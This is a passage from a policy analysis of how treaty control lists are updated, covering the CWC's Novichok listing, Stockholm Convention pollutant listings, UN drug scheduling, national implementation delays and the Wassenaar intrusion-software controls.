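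Using a Novichok as a weapon was therefore already illegal before the listing. An outdated schedule weakens verification, because nobody has to declare the missing chemical under the rules for listed ones, but the ban still applies to it. Most other lists in this field are not backed by a broader ban of this kind. For example, a computer below the Wassenaar performance limit normally needs no licence under that entry, however useful it may be to a weapons designer.

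The criterion is harder to apply than a list because it depends on intent. In February 2026 five European countries said that epibatidine, a toxin found in a poisonous frog, had killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in prison two years earlier, and accused Russia of violating the convention. Meduza's *Russia formally rejects Navalny poisoning allegations* (2026) reports that Russia denied the poisoning and argued that the OPCW should not discuss such toxins, since a separate treaty covers biological and toxin weapons.

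That argument is weak. Schedule 1 has included the natural toxins saxitoxin and ricin since the treaty began, so the convention plainly covers toxins, and nothing stops both treaties from applying to the same substance. But Schedule 1 does not include epibatidine, and Russia's argument would have been much harder to make if it had. The Insider's *UK accuses Moscow of “blatant breach” of Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that Britain formally notified the OPCW of a breach. In July Britain imposed sanctions on nine Russian people and entities for developing chemical weapons, according to ABC News' *UK sanctions Russian labs and people over chemical weapons* (2026).

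The criterion's application to assassinations also matters, because the negotiators of the 1980s were thinking mainly of war between states. In *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, Kelle recommends that the parties formally reaffirm that the criterion applies beyond such wars.

### The simplified procedure

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party propose a change to the schedules. Under paragraph 4, changes to the treaty's annexes can generally use the simplified procedure only if they concern administrative or technical matters, but every change to the Annex on Chemicals must use it. That annex contains both the schedules and the guidelines for deciding which chemicals belong in each, so the parties could apparently revise the guidelines in the same way. They cannot use the procedure to change the rules on challenge inspections, which one party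 can demand of another at short notice.

Paragraph 5 sets the steps and deadlines.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, sends the proposal to all parties | Promptly |
| The Director-General evaluates its consequences | 60 days after receiving it |
| The Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, recommends adoption or rejection | 90 days after receiving it |
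| Any party may object to the recommendation | 90 days after receiving the recommendation |
| If a party objects, the Conference of the States Parties decides | Its next session |
| An approved change takes effect for all parties | 180 days after the Director-General's notice of approval, unless the Council recommends or the Conference decides on another period |

The first two deadlines overlap. In the Novichok case, the Council made its recommendation exactly 90 days after the sponsors submitted their proposal, and the Director-General completed the evaluation within that time. An uncontested change can therefore bind all states parties in about 360 days, half of which is the final notice period.

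If no party objects to the Council's recommendation, it stands, whether the Council recommended adopting or rejecting the proposal. If a party objects to a proposal that the Council supports, the proposal goes to the Conference, where all the parties sit. Under Article VIII, the Conference first seeks consensus on matters of substance. If it still has none after a 24-hour delay, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

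A party that objects to a change in the schedules can force a delay, and because the Conference normally meets once a year, the delay can be long enough for bargaining. But once adopted, the change binds every party, including those that voted against it. A member of the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot be bound by a decision it opposed.

A full amendment to the convention is much harder. A third of the parties must first support holding a special conference. There, a majority of all the parties, or 97 of the present 193, must vote in favour and none may vote against. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify the amendment before it takes effect, after which it binds all the parties, including those that abstained. Each extra vote in favour therefore adds another government that can hold up the amendment by failing to ratify. If the schedules had been part of the convention's main text,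 Russia alone could have kept the Novichoks off them by voting against the change.

### From Salisbury to the new entries

The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) reproduces the two decisions that changed Schedule 1. The sequence below is drawn from those decisions and Kelle's account.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
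| 4 March 2018 | Attackers poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury |
| 12 April 2018 | The OPCW confirms Britain's identification of the chemical |
| 30 June 2018 | Two people in nearby Amesbury are exposed to the same agent, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, later dies |
| 16 October 2018 | The US, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of chemicals |
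| 29 November 2018 | Russia submits its own proposal, with five groups of chemicals |
| 14 January 2019 | The Council recommends the joint proposal by consensus, from which Russia dissociates itself without blocking it |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council declines to recommend the Russian package |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the first recommendation, and Burundi to the second |
| 24 September 2019 | Russia submits a modified proposal without its fifth group |
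| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts both proposals by consensus |
| 10 December 2019 | The Director-General notifies the parties |
| 7 June 2020 | The new entries take effect |

Governments had raised the idea of a change within weeks of the attack. Guatemala asked on 4 April 2018 whether the incident might lead the parties to use Article XV, and two weeks later Russia recommended that the Director-General prepare a draft decision. Neither statement started the procedure, which requires a formal proposal from a party. Kelle, who was a policy officer at the OPCW at the time, thinks those calling for a change did not fully appreciate this. More than six months passed before the three sponsors submitted a proposal.

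Russia, which has always denied carrying out the attack or working on Novichoks, had proposed its five groups as a package. The Director-General found that the fifth, a set of 14 compounds that some publications had described as Novichoks, did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. The Council could not agree on that group, so the whole package failed there. Burundi's objection then sent it to the Conference alongside the joint proposal.

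In late April 2019 Russia offered talks on merging the two proposals, but the sponsors refused and insisted on separate decisions. Little disagreement remained once Russia dropped the fifth group. The chair of the Conference then approved both proposals with a single stroke of the gavel, so neither side had to let the other's proposal go first.

The three sponsors got both of their families added in full, including the agent used in Salisbury. Russia's first two groups changed little, because the compounds in them already fell within those families. Russia also added one further Novichok compound and two families of *carbamates*, nerve agents that differ chemically from Novichoks but affect the body similarly. The US had studied these carbamates as possible weapons during the Cold War, and its army held patents on them, but it never turned them into weapons. Russia could therefore point out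 that the update covered American as well as Soviet research.

Costanzi and Koblentz find that, besides the fifth group, the changes left out a further family of Novichoks that a former Soviet chemist had described in a book, the close relatives of Russia's single compound, and many other carbamates. All the new entries are in part A of the schedule, so the convention gained no new precursors. The Australia Group added those to its export list instead.

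### Families and single compounds

A schedule can name one compound or describe a whole family by its molecular structure. Schedule 1 already did both before 2019, giving sarin and VX as examples of wider families but naming each type of mustard gas separately.

The two proposals show how much the choice matters. Each molecule in one of the sponsors' families has four positions that can hold different groups of atoms. By Kelle's count, two of them can each hold any of 879 carbon chains or a single hydrogen atom, which makes 880 options apiece. The other two hold a pair of chains, for which there are 386,760 combinations:

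Possible structures = 880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 3 × 10^11

That is about 300 billion without counting ring-shaped groups and salts, which remove any upper limit. Russia's versions of the same two families covered seven compounds in total. A chemist could have avoided the Russian entries by slightly lengthening one of the carbon chains, but would have to change the basic structure to avoid the sponsors' entries.

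The broad listings may include some compounds that are not very toxic, as Russia objected. But hardly any legitimate business would face new duties, because the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, had found no commercial source or current use for any of the chemical families it reviewed.

Costanzi and Koblentz recommend extending the method to the chemicals left out. They would replace the single Novichok compound with its whole family, add the missing family and survey the known carbamates for others. They published this advice in April 2020, and events soon supported it. On 20 August, less than eleven weeks after the new entries took effect, Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent in Russia. The OPCW found that the agent resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not one of them. Masterson (2020), in *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds*, reports Koblentz's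 view that it was probably a compound combining features of two of the new entries. Such a compound would have fallen within the missing family.

Schedule 2 has included a broad description of precursors since the original treaty. Kelle notes that this description already covered some of the compounds in the 2018 proposals, although nobody had written it with Novichoks in mind. The new listing placed those compounds under stricter rules.

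But a family entry is harder to use than one that names a single chemical. A customs officer can look up a name, but checking a compound against a structural description takes a chemist, or software that Kelle says still needs work before other officials can use it routinely. Laboratories also have difficulty, because they identify a substance most reliably by comparing it with reference data, and nobody has such data for most of the 300 billion structures. After the 2019 decisions, the OPCW began adding data on some of the newly listed chemicals to its database.

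Drafters can also generalise only from chemicals they know about. A description of Novichoks, however broad, would not have covered the carbamates or epibatidine, which belong to different chemical classes. To cover those, the parties would still need to add a new entry or rely on the general purpose criterion.

### Whether the procedure works

The joint proposal became binding less than 20 months after it was submitted, whereas the amendment to the nuclear material convention took almost 12 years from circulation to entry into force. It bound all 193 parties, including the one its sponsors blamed for the attack. In *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Kimball quotes the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, as saying that the update showed the convention's "adaptability" to changing threats. Costanzi and Koblentz call it a victory for diplomacy, at a time when Russia and Western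 governments were also in conflict over chemical attacks in Syria.

Russia's objection delayed the joint proposal by only roughly eight months, since it would otherwise have taken effect in about October 2019. At Wassenaar, where Russia has a veto, some proposals have been blocked for years. The possibility of a two-thirds vote probably helped, since Russia risked being outvoted at the Conference if it held out and could get most of its own list adopted by compromising.

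The case against the procedure rests on the years before it was used. The convention entered into force in 1997, and its schedules did not change for 22 years, although Western governments had known about the Novichoks since the 1990s. They had kept the agents out of the original negotiations to protect their intelligence sources and to avoid advertising a new class of weapon. The Scientific Advisory Board considered the rumours in 2011 but found nothing it could verify. No state proposed adding the agents to the schedules until after an attack and a subsequent death.

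The first update did not quickly lead to a second. Costanzi Research still recommends adding the missing Novichok family to the schedules, on a page whose table of chemicals dates from May 2025, almost five years after the first attack on Navalny.

This record points to a bigger problem with how proposals begin than with how the parties decide them. Article XV sets a deadline for nearly every step after a government proposes a change, but it does not require anyone to propose one. The Scientific Advisory Board can recommend a change, as it did in 2018, but only a state can start the procedure. The general purpose criterion also makes waiting easier to defend, because governments can correctly say that the unlisted chemical is already illegal as a weapon.

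A fixed review of the schedules, like the annual reviews in the supplier groups, would at least make governments discuss the known omissions, but it would do less about secrecy. When the Director-General asked states for information on new nerve agents in 2018, only Russia publicly acknowledged replying, and it sent papers and patents that had featured in its accusations against the West. Broad family entries help a little because a government can propose one without revealing which compound it knows about. The examples in the joint proposal had not appeared in the open literature as Novichoks, and the proposal did not use the word.

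The Novichoks were also an easy case in one respect, because no industry depended on them. When the US government asked companies in August 2019 how the proposed listings would affect their business, the companies were unlikely to object. Many more governments would have a reason to oppose moving a widely sold industrial chemical into a stricter schedule.

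## Listing by scientific criteria and by vote: pollutants and drugs

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have changed its schedules once. Pollution and drug treaties add substances far more often. The Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants began with 12 chemicals in 2001 and now lists 37. In most years, the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs places new drugs under international control. In both systems, experts assess a substance before governments decide. Listing a pollutant takes several years, and a country can then refuse the listing. A new opioid can come under binding control about seven months after the experts meet.

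### From proposal to recommendation

A persistent organic pollutant breaks down slowly, builds up in living tissue, travels far from its source and harms people or wildlife. Any party to the convention may propose listing one. The secretariat checks that the proposal is complete and passes it to the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee, a group of 31 government-appointed experts who meet about once a year.

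Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2026) describes the stages of the committee's work. The committee first screens the proposal against the criteria in the convention's Annex D. If the chemical passes, the committee writes a risk profile to assess whether long-range spread is likely to cause enough harm to warrant global action. It then prepares a risk management evaluation, which compares possible controls, including their costs and the available substitutes. Finally, it recommends whether the Conference of the Parties, which meets every two years, should list the chemical in Annex A (elimination), Annex B (restriction) or Annex C (by-products that countries must reduce).

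The committee seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds vote as a last resort. A party whose proposal fails can resubmit it. If it fails again, the party can ask the Conference to override the committee and send the proposal forward.

### The criteria and their numbers

The Stockholm Convention's *Annex D Information Requirements and Screening Criteria* sets four tests. Three have numerical thresholds, but a chemical can pass those tests without meeting the thresholds.

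| Property | Numerical test | Other ways to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life above two months in water, or six months in soil or sediment | Other evidence of sufficient persistence |
| Bioaccumulation | Concentration factor above 5,000 in aquatic species or, without such data, log Kow above 5 | High accumulation in other species, high toxicity, or monitoring data from living things |
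| Long-range transport | Half-life in air above two days, if the chemical travels mainly by air | Measurements or monitoring data from places far from the source |
| Adverse effects | None | Evidence of harm, or toxicity data that indicate potential harm |

A half-life is the time in which half of a substance disappears. If the half-life is six months, a sixteenth of the substance is left after two years. A concentration factor of 5,000 means that a fish in water with one nanogram of the chemical per litre ends up with about 5,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. Log Kow is a laboratory substitute for that measurement. It compares how readily a chemical dissolves in water and in octanol, an oily alcohol that behaves somewhat like body fat. A value of 5 means the chemical dissolves 100,000 times more readily in octanol than in water.

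The insecticide chlorpyrifos, which the Conference listed in 2025, shows how much the alternative criteria matter. Its half-life is often only weeks or a few months in farm soil, but can exceed a year in soil heavily treated against termites. Reference databases give a concentration factor in fish of about 1,400 and a log Kow of 4.7, both below the limits, though individual studies vary. The bioaccumulation case therefore rested more on chlorpyrifos's high toxicity.

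Chlorpyrifos falls even further short of the figure for air. Its vapour has an estimated half-life of about four hours in sunlit air, so after two days, or 12 half-lives, only one part in 4,096 should remain. Yet scientists have found it in the Arctic, probably because cold, darkness and attachment to dust slow its breakdown. Under Annex D, measurements far from the source can satisfy the test.

India, a large user of chlorpyrifos, disputed this. According to AgriBusiness Global's *India*, it argued that the country's heat breaks the chemical down quickly and that no Indian data showed it travelling to the Arctic. The first point may well be true, but Annex D doesn't require a chemical to persist in every climate, and a treaty about pollutants that end up in cold places has good reason to consider how they behave there.

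### Majority, opt-out and opt-in

Under the Stockholm Convention (2001), the Conference of the Parties must try to reach consensus on a listing. If every effort fails, three-quarters of the parties present and voting can adopt it. The UN Secretary-General then notifies all parties, and each has one year to state in writing that it cannot accept the change. The listing binds all other parties when the year ends. A party that opted out can withdraw its objection at any time.

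Article 25(4) lets a state declare, when it joins, that no change to Annexes A, B or C will bind it until it ratifies that change. China, India, Russia, Canada and Australia are among those that chose this opt-in. For them, a listing is much like an ordinary treaty amendment and can take as long to become binding. In 2020 India's cabinet approved ratifying the listings of seven chemicals, five of which the Conference had added in 2009.

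The opt-out also protects governments that agree with a listing but are slow to legislate. In a proposal for joining the convention, the European Commission (2003) sought to require notice of non-acceptance if the EU had not implemented a listing within the year, so that the EU would not be in breach.

The parties protected the criteria in Annex D more strongly than the lists. They can change those criteria only by consensus, and no party can opt out of a change. A majority can outvote opponents to list a chemical, but it can't change the criteria to make that chemical qualify.

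The Conference seems never to have used its three-quarters majority to list a chemical. The committee, however, moved the insecticide endosulfan through its review by vote between 2008 and 2010, over the objections of India's member. The Conference then listed endosulfan by consensus in 2011, with exemptions for named crops and pests.

### How long a listing takes

In 2021, parties proposed the three chemicals that were listed in 2025, and the committee screened them all in January 2022. Besides chlorpyrifos, the chemicals were medium-chain chlorinated paraffins (MCCPs), which make plastics flexible, and long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids (PFCAs), which repel water and grease.

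| Stage | Chlorpyrifos | MCCPs and long-chain PFCAs |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | January 2022 | January 2022 |
| Risk profile | October 2023 | September 2022 |
| Risk management evaluation | September 2024 | October 2023, with additions in September 2024 |
| Conference decision | May 2025 | May 2025 |
| Notice to the parties | 16 December 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| Opt-out period ends | 16 December 2026 | 16 December 2026 |

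The proposals will therefore have taken over five years to bind anyone. Seven months of that passed between the Conference's decision and the notice that started the one-year period, the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025). The plastic additive UV-328 moved faster, from a Swiss proposal in 2020 to a listing in 2023.

The committee deferred chlorpyrifos for a year in 2022, but the Conference still listed it alongside the others, because they had missed the 2023 Conference and had to wait for the next one. A deferral at the wrong point in the cycle causes a longer delay. In 2024 the committee agreed that a Swiss proposal on brominated dioxins, toxic by-products of burning waste and plastics, met the screening criteria. A year later it could not agree on the risk profile. *Experts defer decision on new dioxins* (BRS Secretariat, 2025) reports that members accepted that the chemicals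 had all the properties of a persistent organic pollutant, but not that global controls were warranted yet. Some wanted stronger evidence connecting long-range transport to effects on human health.

The committee was to consider a revised draft of the dioxin profile in September 2026, along with first proposals from Norway and the EU on two flame retardants. Even if it approved the profile then, the risk management evaluation would normally follow in autumn 2027, after that year's Conference. A one-year delay in the committee would therefore postpone a listing from 2027 to 2029.

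The campaign network IPEN objects to this in *Chemical review panel delays action highly toxic substances threatening health and environment*, arguing that most members thought the evidence sufficient and that a few individuals blocked progress. If so, the committee's habits are more to blame than its rules, which let two-thirds of the members outvote the rest. Members may have had good reasons not to force a vote. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 3 October 2025* (2025) reports that they were asking one another how many studies a risk profile must cite to count as conclusive. Annex D sets numerical criteria, but no number defines how much harm a risk profile must show, so the argument shifts to the profile.

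### Exemptions

The Conference banned chlorpyrifos with 22 exemptions, according to Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention*. Eighteen are for crops, each with its own list of pests. These crops include barley, rice, maize, wheat, cotton and soybeans, so much of the insecticide's agricultural market can continue for now. The other four exemptions are for controlling leaf-cutting ants, locusts, cattle ticks, and termites and borers in building foundations.

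A government must register to use an exemption, and the register is public. Under Article 4 (as reproduced on the treaty portal InforMEA), a registration normally expires five years after the listing takes effect, and the Conference can extend it by up to five more years. An annex entry can set other dates. For example, manufacturers may use MCCPs in certain metalworking fluids until 2036, and in spare parts for vehicles, medical devices and defence equipment until 2041 or the end of the product's life, whichever comes first.

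The MCCP entry also contains a threshold with its own review schedule. The convention normally exempts a listed chemical present only as an unintended trace, but MCCPs lose this exemption when they exceed 3% of a mixture by weight. The Conference must review the figure at its fourteenth meeting, due in 2029, and at every second meeting after that, with the aim of lowering it. Most of the control lists described so far have no instruction that sets both the date of the next review and the direction of change.

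Governments can also add exemptions after a listing. In 2025 the Conference reopened the two-year-old entry on UV-328 to allow its use in sealant tape and adhesives for aircraft, according to a notice from the South African government. In Down To Earth's *New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical*, the environmental lawyer Giulia Carlini complains that governments at the Conference added exemptions the committee had never discussed. In her view, this political choice undermines the scientific recommendation.

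Her complaint identifies a real gap, because the committee examines whether each exemption is needed and the Conference can skip that step. But a ban without exemptions might not have passed. The Rotterdam Convention offers a rough comparison. IISD's *BRS COPs protect health and environment by making visible the invisible* reports that governments failed to list chlorpyrifos under Rotterdam days after agreeing to eliminate it under the Stockholm Convention. A Rotterdam listing would have required much less of governments, which only have to share information about a listed chemical before trading it. But they had no exemptions to bargain with, and they needed consensus because they could not fall back on a majority vote. Either difference could explain the result.

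### Whether governments follow the committee

There is little systematic research on this, but the record of amendments to the annexes is fairly clear. The UK government's *Amendments to the Annexes of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024) shows that every regular Conference from 2009 to 2022 amended them. The 2023 and 2025 Conferences did so too. The Conference has listed nearly every chemical the committee recommended, though sometimes after a delay. In 2015, for example, it banned the production of hexachlorobutadiene, an industrial solvent, but it did not list the chemical as a by-product until 2017. Governments mostly accept the committee's view of which chemicals are dangerous and negotiate over who may keep using them.

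That success rate may overstate how well the system works. Governments appoint the committee's members, and a member whose country makes a chemical can press for more data long before the committee recommends anything. While India's expert was opposing the listing of endosulfan, the Indian state owned a company that made it. Members have to declare conflicts of interest, but declarations address private shareholdings better than loyalty to the government that appointed them.

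### Scheduling a drug by vote

The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs covers opioids, cocaine and cannabis. The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances covers most other controlled drugs, such as amphetamines and synthetic cannabinoids. A party to either convention or the World Health Organization (WHO) can start the process of listing a drug. A WHO expert committee assesses the drug, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, votes on the recommendation.

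| | 1961 convention | 1971 convention |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Similar abuse and ill effects to drugs already listed, or convertible into one | Dependence or similar abuse, with a public health problem that warrants control |
| Majority | Simple majority of members present and voting | Two-thirds of all members, now 36 |
| Takes effect | On receipt of the Secretary-General's notice | 180 days after the notice |
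| Refusal | None | Partial, in exceptional circumstances |

*Nitazenes* are synthetic opioids, and many are stronger than fentanyl. The WHO committee reviewed two of them, N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene and N-desethyl etonitazene, on 20 to 22 October 2025. Laboratories had confirmed both in fatal overdoses, including cases with no other opioid present. They had also found N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene in fake medicines, whose buyers may not know what they are taking. Neither drug had a recognised medical use.

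In March 2026, the Commission voted 48 to none, with Qatar abstaining, to control the first nitazene, and 49 to none to control the second, according to a transcript published by the United Nations (2026). It also voted 49 to none to control MDMB-FUBINACA, a synthetic cannabinoid, under the 1971 convention. The Secretary-General sent out the decisions on 29 May. UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026) gives that day as the effective date for the nitazenes and 25 November for the cannabinoid decision, which is subject to the 180-day rule.

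These votes also bound most parties, which have no seat on the Commission. A party that disagrees can ask the UN Economic and Social Council to review a decision, but the decision stays in force during the review. Under the 1971 convention, a party can give notice that it can't apply all the controls, though it must still apply a minimum set. Neither treaty has an opt-in like Stockholm's.

The difference between the two majorities matters when governments disagree. In December 2020 the Commission voted 27 to 25, with one abstention, to remove cannabis from the strictest schedule of the 1961 convention, as WHO had recommended. That result would have been nine votes short under the 1971 rule, which in effect counts absences and abstentions as votes against.

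WHO also controls what reaches a vote. Under the 1961 convention, the Commission can accept or reject a recommendation but can't substitute its own. In late 2025, after a review requested by Bolivia, WHO recommended keeping coca leaf in Schedule I. According to WHO, the Commission held no vote on this in March 2026 because the recommendation required no change. Governments that wanted looser controls therefore had no proposal to vote for. At the same session, Kenya urged WHO to evaluate the painkiller tramadol and to continue its discussions on ketamine, an anaesthetic that many poorer hospitals depend on.

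The votes on nitazenes were nearly unanimous even though the Commission agrees on little else. *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026), by IDPC, a network of drug policy groups, describes the end of the "Vienna consensus", the Commission's long-standing practice of adopting resolutions without a vote. Scheduling did not depend on this practice because the treaties already provided for votes.

### Provisional control

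The 1961 convention lets the Commission act before WHO has finished assessing a drug. Once a party or WHO has notified the Secretary-General about the drug, the Commission can require all parties to apply Schedule I controls provisionally until it makes its final decision. The 1971 convention asks parties only to examine whether to apply controls provisionally on their own.

Under such an order, the drug stays under control while experts deliberate, so delay works against those who want it freely available instead of those who want it controlled. The Commission must still meet and decide to issue the order, and it used the ordinary procedure for the two nitazenes. The power would help most with a drug that spreads quickly just after a session of the WHO committee, which usually meets once a year. Some proposals for an international AI body include a similar emergency power over thresholds.

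### What fixed criteria depend on

Written criteria limit what a government can credibly argue. When the committee screened chlorpyrifos, India had to argue about breakdown rates and Arctic data, because usefulness isn't a screening criterion. It had to make its economic case later, when the committee and the Conference considered exemptions. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, by contrast, a member can block an entry without giving a technical reason.

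The Stockholm numbers have lasted since 2001 because they describe physical properties, such as a molecule's half-life in cold soil, that do not change after the parties have listed it. The training compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, so compute has no fixed relation to harm. If a committee applied a FLOP criterion in the same way, the criterion would soon be outdated.

Even the chemical measures did not work for every pollutant. PFOS, a stain repellent that the Conference listed in 2009, binds to proteins instead of dissolving in fat, so log Kow is a poor predictor of whether it accumulates, and its measured concentration factor in fish was below the 5,000 threshold. But it reached high levels in polar bears and other predators, and the committee could use that evidence because Annex D also accepts accumulation "in other species". A strictly numerical rule would have missed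 PFOS, and the parties would have needed consensus to correct the rule.

The test for listing drugs has no numerical thresholds that could go out of date. It compares each new substance with those already on the list, which suits opioids whose makers keep altering the molecule. But WHO needs evidence of use and harm, so people have often died before it recommends control. The Commission listed four nitazenes in March 2025 and two more a year later, and chemists can make others. China told the Commission that it had already controlled nitazenes and synthetic cannabinoids as whole classes, the same remedy the sponsors of the Novichok listing chose. A class listing under the UN treaties would cover new variants before they harmed anyone, but WHO would have to judge substances that nobody has yet tested, some of which might be useful medicines.

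## The delay between an international decision and national law

The UN's decision to control two nitazenes has bound governments since May 2026, but it did not by itself make selling the drugs a crime anywhere. Courts convict dealers and fine exporters under national law, so most changes to an international list do not bind companies or laboratories until a government adds them to its own rules.

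Canada's government said in the *Order Amending the Export Control List* (Canada Gazette, 2021) that it could not legally stop a shipment of an item that the export control regimes had agreed to control unless the item was also on Canada's own list. Treaties usually need national law too. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each party to pass laws that apply its bans to people on its territory, and sets no penalties for individuals itself.

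### Four routes into national law

In theory, the quickest route is *automatic incorporation*, in which a national law refers to the international list "as amended from time to time". Canada adopted this wording for its export controls in 2021. Before then, officials updated a guide of more than 350 pages, in English and French, and the government then amended a regulation to bring the new version into force. Short staffing, elections and other priorities could delay that amendment for years. Now the new controls take effect 30 days after the department publishes the guide online, but the order sets no deadline for publishing it, so the department can still delay a change.

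Other countries leave the final step to a minister or an official. In Australia, changes to the export list take effect once the defence minister signs them and officials register them. New Zealand's customs law lets officials change the export list by publishing a new version online.

In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security writes a rule for each set of changes, and the rule can take effect on the day it is published. The bureau can also choose which changes to adopt first. After the 2018 Wassenaar plenary, it began with new technologies that it thought would "warrant early implementation", according to Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies*. That first rule contained only items that had not been controlled before, so exporters had to wait longer for any relaxation of existing controls.

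The EU replaces its entire dual-use list, Annex I, about once a year. The Commission combines the previous year's changes from the four supplier regimes into one text and adopts it as a delegated act, usually in September or October. After the two-month scrutiny period, the new list applies in all 27 countries without national legislation, although national authorities still issue licences and punish violations. Exporters have to learn only one new list a year, but a change that the Australia Group adopts in June can wait about 17 months for the following year's update.

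### How long adoption takes

The table shows when the US and the EU put three sets of Wassenaar decisions into force, with the approximate delay after each plenary.

| Wassenaar plenary | US | EU |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Some new technologies in May 2019 (5 months), the rest in September 2020 (21 months) | December 2019 (13 months) |
| December 2021 | Four technologies in August 2022 (8 months), the rest in February 2023 (14 months) | January 2023 (13 months) |
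| December 2022 | October 2023 (10 months) | December 2023 (12 months) |

The later American dates come from Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020) and from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) and *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions and Request for Comments* (2023). WTTL's *BIS Finalizes Wassenaar Implementation* describes the early rule of August 2022. The EU's pace is steadier, and its update after the 2024 plenary took 11 months. American timing depends more on how urgent officials consider an item. Britain and Japan also amend their regulations after each plenary.

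National adoption therefore takes about as long as the Arrangement's annual negotiating cycle. A proposal that experts first discuss in spring may not bind a European company until the end of the following year, even if no government objects.

The 2019 change to the chemical schedules allows a cleaner comparison, because the treaty set the same date, 7 June 2020, for everyone.

| Country | National measure | Date | Delay |
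|---|---|---|---|
| India | Addition to the national schedule | 7 June 2020 | None |
| Australia | Chemical weapons and import regulations | 7 June 2020 | None |
| US | Chemical weapons and export regulations | 7 January 2021 | 7 months |
| Canada | Import permit list | Approved 24 June 2022 | 24 months |
| Canada | Removal of the old list from its chemical weapons act | 20 June 2024 | 48 months |

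India published its notice on 13 May 2020, less than four weeks before the deadline, according to Enviliance's *India publishes notification to add toxic chemicals*. Australia had to coordinate more government agencies. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997* describes how the office asked industry about the chemicals and found that nobody in the country had ever had an interest in making or using them. The office then amended its own regulations, worked with the border agency on the import rules and checked with the defence department that the export list already covered the chemicals.

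The US and Canada were slower, although both had sponsored the proposal. The American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations* (2021), took effect on the day it was published, so the delay came from preparing it. The pandemic may have contributed, but Australia and India met the deadline in the same months. Canada's import list was a regulation that ministers could change without a vote in Parliament, yet the change still took two years, as Willson International's *Amendment to the Import Control List (Chemical Weapons)* shows. A quick legal procedure does little to shorten the delay if the government doesn't treat the change as urgent.

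### Canada's two dates

Canada was almost certainly bound by the chemical amendments in June 2020, although its treaty records list them as entering into force for the country eight months later, on 5 February 2021. CBW Events reported from the 2019 conference that states did not have to take any action with the treaty's depositary for the change to bind them. Canadian officials told a Senate committee in December 2020 that the new entries had applied to Canadians since 7 June, according to the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2020).

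Neither the Canada Treaty Series nor the Government of Canada's online treaty database explains the later date. That date probably marks the end of a step in Canada's own treaty procedure. The database shows similar gaps for several other annex changes, including amendments to the lists of endangered species and hazardous wastes. It also lists the chemical amendments as entering into force generally on 27 November 2019, the day the conference adopted them, so its dates are a poor guide to when such changes become binding.

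The new entries could apply in Canada before Parliament acted because the chemical weapons act defined the convention by reference to the treaty's text and gave the treaty precedence over the copy of the schedules printed in the act. The printed copy was out of date, which had no legal effect but could mislead anyone who relied on it. Dan Costello, a senior foreign ministry official, told the senators that he had asked his staff why nobody had foreseen the need for updates. He attributed this to optimism after the Cold War, when people did not expect to add new chemical weapons to the list.

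Removing the copy took more than four years. The government introduced a bill on 10 March 2020, the day Global Affairs Canada released *Government of Canada amends Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (2020). That bill lapsed when the government ended the parliamentary session that summer, and a second lapsed with the 2021 election. A third, introduced in June 2022, did not reach its main House of Commons debate until December 2023. In the House of Commons of Canada's *House of Commons Hansard #269 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2023), Liberals and Conservatives blame each other for the delay but agree that the bill should pass. It became the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (2024), which is a few lines long.

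### The intrusion-software controls

A government may also be late because it has found a fault in the agreed text. In December 2013, Wassenaar members agreed to control tools for breaking into other people's computers, after researchers found that governments that spied on dissidents had products from European companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team.

The new entry defined *intrusion software* as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. The software must also either extract or change data, or divert a program from its normal path to run someone else's instructions. Members controlled the products used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because victims would then have needed a licence to carry an infected phone abroad.

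The definition also describes code that many security researchers write. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often builds an *exploit*, code that uses the flaw to make a program run outside instructions. The researcher then explains the exploit to the company that can fix the program. If the company is abroad, that explanation could count as an export of technology for developing intrusion software.

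The EU added the entry to its list at the end of 2014. In May 2015 the US Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule that would have required a licence for every destination except Canada and made almost no licence exceptions available. The bureau would also have refused licences by default for products that included or supported attacks on undisclosed flaws. It received more than 250 comments, most of them critical. Google wrote that it might need thousands, or even tens of thousands, of licences to continue its security work. Companies also objected that they might need a licence to discuss a flaw with their own foreign engineers, and that an attack can spread worldwide in hours while a licence takes weeks.

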